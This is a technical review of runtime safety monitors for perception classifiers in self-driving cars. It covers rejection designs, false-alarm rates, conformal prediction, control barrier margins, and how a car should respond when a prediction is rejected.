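Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, argue that developers should stop trying to build a classifier that is never wrong and treat the classifier as an unreliable part of a larger system. A missing output is easier to handle than a wrong one because the rest of the system can detect that it is missing. An ideal fail-controlled classifier would reject all of its wrong predictions and no others.

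They describe nine designs. Five monitor a single classifier: a built-in self-check, a timer that detects unusually fast or slow computation, a check on the input, a check on the output, and a "safety wrapper" that checks both input and output. The other four combine several classifiers. Recovery blocks try the classifiers in turn until one accepts the input, two designs use a plain or a weighted vote, and "stacking" trains another classifier on the outputs of the others.

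On network intrusion data, a safety wrapper lowered the share of undetected errors from 12.3% to 2.5% by rejecting 22.3% of the inputs, but only 44% of the rejected predictions were wrong. On control-system failure data, several designs rejected almost all of the errors and hardly anything else.

Khokhar and colleagues also tested unknown inputs on the intrusion data by removing some types of attack from the training set. A random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) with a confidence threshold of 0.8 rejected none of these new attacks, while a check on the input rejected 83%. The forest's result clearly shows that confidence can fail to reveal novelty, but it may overstate the danger because the task had only two classes, normal and attack, so the forest could still have labelled some of the new attacks correctly.

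For images, they made unknown inputs by rotating and recolouring test pictures, adding noise, and using generative networks and adversarial changes. These are the shares that four designs rejected:

| Design | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold of 0.8 | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Voting | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Stacking | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| Safety wrapper | 100% | 87% | 89% |

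The wrapper's lead comes from its input check, and that result is doubtful. The paper reports that the input check alone rejected at least 83% of these unknown images, but an average of only 3.2% of all images in the full test sets. Unknown images made up a fifth of those sets, so rejecting 83% of them would mean rejecting at least 16.6% of all images, and the two figures can't both be right for the same test. Most of the unknown images also show known things with a changed appearance, so even a sound result would tell us little about how the check handles a new kind of object, such as a deer.

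The same group's latest design is SPROUT, a wrapper for any classifier that outputs class probabilities. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026), the version for images computes five measures: one minus the softmax confidence, the entropy, whether one other network agrees with the label, how much a group of five other networks agrees with it, and how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the picture. An autoencoder is a network that compresses and restores an input, and it tends to restore unfamiliar inputs less accurately. A set of small decision trees then uses the five measures to accept or reject the prediction. These trees learn from other datasets, so in principle a developer can reuse them for a new task.

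With SPROUT, the share of undetected errors for one network on photographs of food fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. SPROUT rejected almost all errors on CIFAR-10 but helped only slightly on flowers and faces. It made classification about five times slower. By the usual measure of importance, agreement with the group of other networks contributed 48% of the trees' decisions and the autoencoder only 9%, so SPROUT works largely as an ensemble. The ensemble's members all started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same pictures, so they will share many blind spots. The tests contained no new classes that would have revealed them.

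Khokhar and colleagues call the pursuit of a correct classifier a waste of time and resources, since people also trust human drivers and surgeons who make mistakes. They are right that a system needs a plan for errors. But rejection can't replace accuracy, because even a perfect monitor has to reject every wrong prediction. In one of their best results, the classifier was wrong on 22.6% of its inputs, and no errors went undetected, but 22.6% of the inputs were rejected. A car whose camera gave no answer more than a fifth of the time would be little use. A better classifier would have reduced both errors and rejections, so developers need to work on accuracy and rejection together.

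### False alarms per hour

Test results usually give the share of images a monitor rejects, but a passenger experiences alarms per hour. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames and the system judges each frame separately, it will raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows something novel, and the monitor catches 60% of those frames. That gives 0.36 novel frames and about 0.2 true alarms an hour, so there are more than 8,000 false alarms for each true one. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the developers would need a threshold that accepts 99.997% of familiar frames. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about 108,000 independent familiar frames without a false alarm. FPR95 doesn't measure how many novel frames the monitor would still catch at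 that threshold.

The system can instead combine frames over time. Suppose it looks at each second as a block of ten frames and raises an alarm only if enough of them exceed the threshold. If the monitor's errors were independent from frame to frame, and a novel object stayed in view for the whole second, the binomial distribution would give:

| Frames needed for an alarm | False alarms per hour | Novel objects caught |
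|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.23 | 83% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01 | 63% |

If each novel object appears in ten frames, the car meets a novel object about once every 28 hours. Under the five-in-ten rule, the monitor would raise about eight false alarms for each true one, instead of more than 8,000, and would also catch more of the objects.

Frames from one drive are far from independent, however. If all ten frames in a second got the same verdict, the monitor would raise 180 false alarms an hour under any of the three rules and catch 60% of the objects, because ten copies of one verdict carry no more information than one. A real monitor will fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Low sun, for example, may trigger it for minutes at a time. Developers can only find out where it falls by counting separate alarms on long recordings of ordinary driving. Waiting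 for ten frames also delays the response, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to offer a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single label, it outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A common version works like this:

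1. The developers take n labelled images that the network did not train on and compute a score for each, such as one minus the probability of the true class.
2. They sort the scores. For n = 99 and a target of 95%, they take the 95th smallest as the limit q.
3. For a new image, the set contains every class whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most q.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 95 is at least 95%. This holds for any network, even a badly overconfident one, as long as the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely.

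Unknown unknowns violate this assumption, because a new kind of object comes from a different source than the calibration images. Suppose q is 0.2 and the network gives a deer a probability of 0.94 for "car". The score of "car" is 0.06, so the set contains only "car", as it would for an ordinary car. No larger set would be right either, since none of the network's classes fits a deer. Even if the calibration images included deer, the guarantee would hold only on average over all images, so a method could be right 95% of the time and still be wrong about every deer.

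Developers can also use the same procedure to set a novelty-score threshold that rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch. The limit again holds only for exchangeable data, and consecutive video frames from a new street aren't exchangeable with a calibration set from elsewhere. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes a similar criticism of control methods that use conformal prediction to bound perception errors. The bounds come from familiar data, so the error on an unfamiliar measurement can exceed them. Other methods give guarantees when the data shifts, but they need new correct labels during operation or a known limit on the size of the shift.

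### Slowing, stopping and handing over

How strongly the car should respond depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be that probability, H the harm that the response prevents if the alarm is real, and C the harm it causes if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if

p · H > (1 − p) · C

For the single-frame alarm, H would have to be more than 8,000 times as large as C. For the alarm that needs five frames in ten, H would only have to be 8 times as large as C, if we optimistically assume that the frames are independent. A sensible system therefore starts with a mild response and strengthens it if the alarm persists.

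Slowing down is often the best first response, because stopping distance falls faster than speed. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second delay, it needs about 49 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and about 31 metres from 15. Slowing down this much when there is no need delays the passengers by a few seconds.

What the system should do after rejecting a prediction depends on why the monitor raised the alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes new kinds of object from degraded images. If the camera is faulty, a backup sensor or a program that removes noise may restore a correct prediction. If the object belongs to none of the network's classes, the network cannot give a correct prediction, so the car has to treat the object as an obstacle of unknown type and leave room around it.

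The simplest cautious rule is to brake for anything a laser detects in the car's path. Ferreira and colleagues consider this too conservative, because a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for another moving vehicle, and the laser alone can't distinguish them. The rule is more reasonable as a fallback when the perception network has rejected its own prediction, since the car then brakes this way for only a small share of the objects it encounters.

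The right response to a rejection also depends on the task. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar's group notes that a traffic-sign reader can reject some frames as long as it recognises the sign early enough for the car to react. A rejection by a pedestrian detector may have to trigger emergency braking. In traditional railway systems, components exchange messages in regular cycles, and if one sends nothing for several cycles, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state. A classifier that can reject predictions fits this scheme well.

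Handing control to a person takes time. A driver who has been reading may need five seconds to understand the scene. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 100 metres in that time, so it must slow down on its own while it waits. A remote operator must also rely on the same cameras the perception model uses, and these may be useless in heavy smoke.

Stopping after a rejected prediction is sometimes impossible or dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in the air. If its runway detector rejects its output during an approach, the crew or the autopilot can climb away and try again, but this takes fuel, and the haze may still be there on the second approach. A stopped car is dangerous on a motorway, on a level crossing or in a tunnel. The Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke in June 2026 stopped inside an active fire scene, where an empty vehicle can block a fire engine. Cars with the same network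 tend to reject the same scenes, so one large fire could leave a whole fleet stopped in the surrounding streets.

Where stopping immediately would be unsafe, developers have to define a safe manoeuvre in advance, such as leaving a crossing before stopping or moving to the hard shoulder at low speed. The car must be able to do this with whatever perception it has left. Yun and Azizan point out that switching to a fallback controller fails if the switch comes too late, and that a plan to return to familiar conditions fails if the vehicle can't avoid unfamiliar ones.

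### Wider margins instead of a switch

A system can also increase its safety margin as uncertainty grows, rather than drawing a sharp line between accepting and rejecting a prediction. ATOM-CBF does this with a control barrier function, a function B of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive as long as the vehicle is safe. For instance, B could be the gap to the car ahead minus 5 metres. The smaller B is, the more slowly the controller may let it shrink. If B may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the car may close a gap of 25 metres at up to 10 metres per second, and a gap of 9 metres at up to 2 metres per second.

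This rule assumes that the vehicle knows its state, while in practice a network estimates it from an image or a lidar scan y. ATOM-CBF adds a margin for the network's error:

1. On familiar calibration data, the developers compute an uncertainty score U(y) for each measurement, for example from the disagreement within an ensemble, and compare it with the network's true error.
2. They discard measurements whose uncertainty is far from the average.
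3. They find the largest ratio r of error to uncertainty in the rest.
4. During operation, the system assumes an error of up to ε(y) = r · U(y). If the state has several parts, each has its own r, and ε is the length of the resulting vector.
5. A filter picks the command u closest to the one the planner wanted that still satisfies

dB/dt − ε(y) · (L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −κ(B)

Here κ(B) is the allowed rate, half of B in the example, and L₁ and L₂ are constants that limit how much an error in the state can change the other terms. Suppose the largest error on familiar data was 5 metres per unit of uncertainty. A scan with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.5 metres, and an unfamiliar one with an uncertainty of 0.6 gets 3 metres. If the extra term then comes to 4 metres per second, the car can close the 25-metre gap at no more than 6 metres per second instead of 10.

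Yun and Azizan report that the method kept a simulated race car with lidar and a simulated four-legged robot with a camera safe when their measurements were unfamiliar. The method needs no correct labels during operation and no information about how the data have changed. They correctly describe the assurance as empirical, because nothing guarantees that the ratio of error to uncertainty stays the same on unfamiliar data.

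This design handles confident errors poorly. If the network is badly wrong but U(y) is low, the margin stays small. Step 2 makes this worse because it discards outliers partly to remove measurements with almost no uncertainty but a substantial error. Keeping them would make r so large that the robot would hardly move, but discarding them means the calibration ignores these confident errors. The method therefore extends protection to unfamiliar inputs only if the uncertainty score recognises them, and does not cover unknown unknowns in the strict sense.

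Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, adjust the network's estimate rather than the controller's margin. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Before deployment, they use data to train a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones, to predict which true states could have produced each estimate in conditions such as rain and fog. If the perception network estimates a gap of 30 metres, for instance, the Bayesian network may give a range of 18 to 34 metres for the true gap. The system then chooses the riskiest state in this range, here 18 metres, and the controller acts as if it were true.

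Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulation on 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated a safety rule. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and took only 2.8% longer on average to complete the corrected scenarios. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining violations to ranges that did not fully capture the perception network's errors. Because the test included only scenarios in which the uncorrected system had failed, it didn't measure whether the correction disturbs driving that was already safe.

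The method relies on experts to name the environmental conditions that matter. It can correct for fog because somebody listed fog and the developers collected data in it. A disturbance that nobody listed is missing from the data, so the range may be narrow and wrong. The method therefore works well for conditions that experts anticipated, even when the network remains confident in them, because the range depends on past errors and not on the network's own score.

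### Whether the monitor makes the vehicle safer

Coverage and selective risk describe the component but leave out the harm a rejection can cause. In 2022, Guérin and colleagues proposed three measures that can include this harm. Developers first assign every possible outcome one value for its effect on safety and another for its effect on the mission. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety. Residual hazard is the remaining gap in safety between the monitored system and an ideally safe one. Availability cost is the loss in mission value.

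Dario and colleagues used the simplest version for their runway detector, in which every undetected error counts the same and a rejection does no harm. The general version can give a different verdict on the same monitor. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and each undetected error causes 10 units of harm. The monitor rejects 60 of the errors and 200 correct predictions. Without the monitor the harm is 1,000 units. With it, the 40 remaining errors cause 400 units, and the 260 rejections add an amount that depends on what the car does:

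| Response to a rejection | Harm per rejection | Residual hazard | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down slightly | 0.1 | 426 | 574 |
| Brake hard in town | 1 | 660 | 340 |
| Stop on a motorway | 4 | 1,440 | −440 |

The monitor has the same AUROC, coverage and selective risk in all three rows, but in the last one the car would be safer without it. The monitor makes the car safer only if each rejection causes less than about 2.3 units of harm. How much availability the car loses also depends on how it responds to a rejection. It loses the benefit of 200 correct predictions if it stops each time, but very little if it only slows down.

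Ferreira and colleagues also want testers to include every threat identified in a safety analysis, because a monitor may catch one kind and miss another. For a car, this means calculating the three values separately for fog, a dirty lens and objects outside the known classes. Otherwise, a monitor that rejects most foggy images but accepts every image of a deer could still have a good average because of the foggy images.
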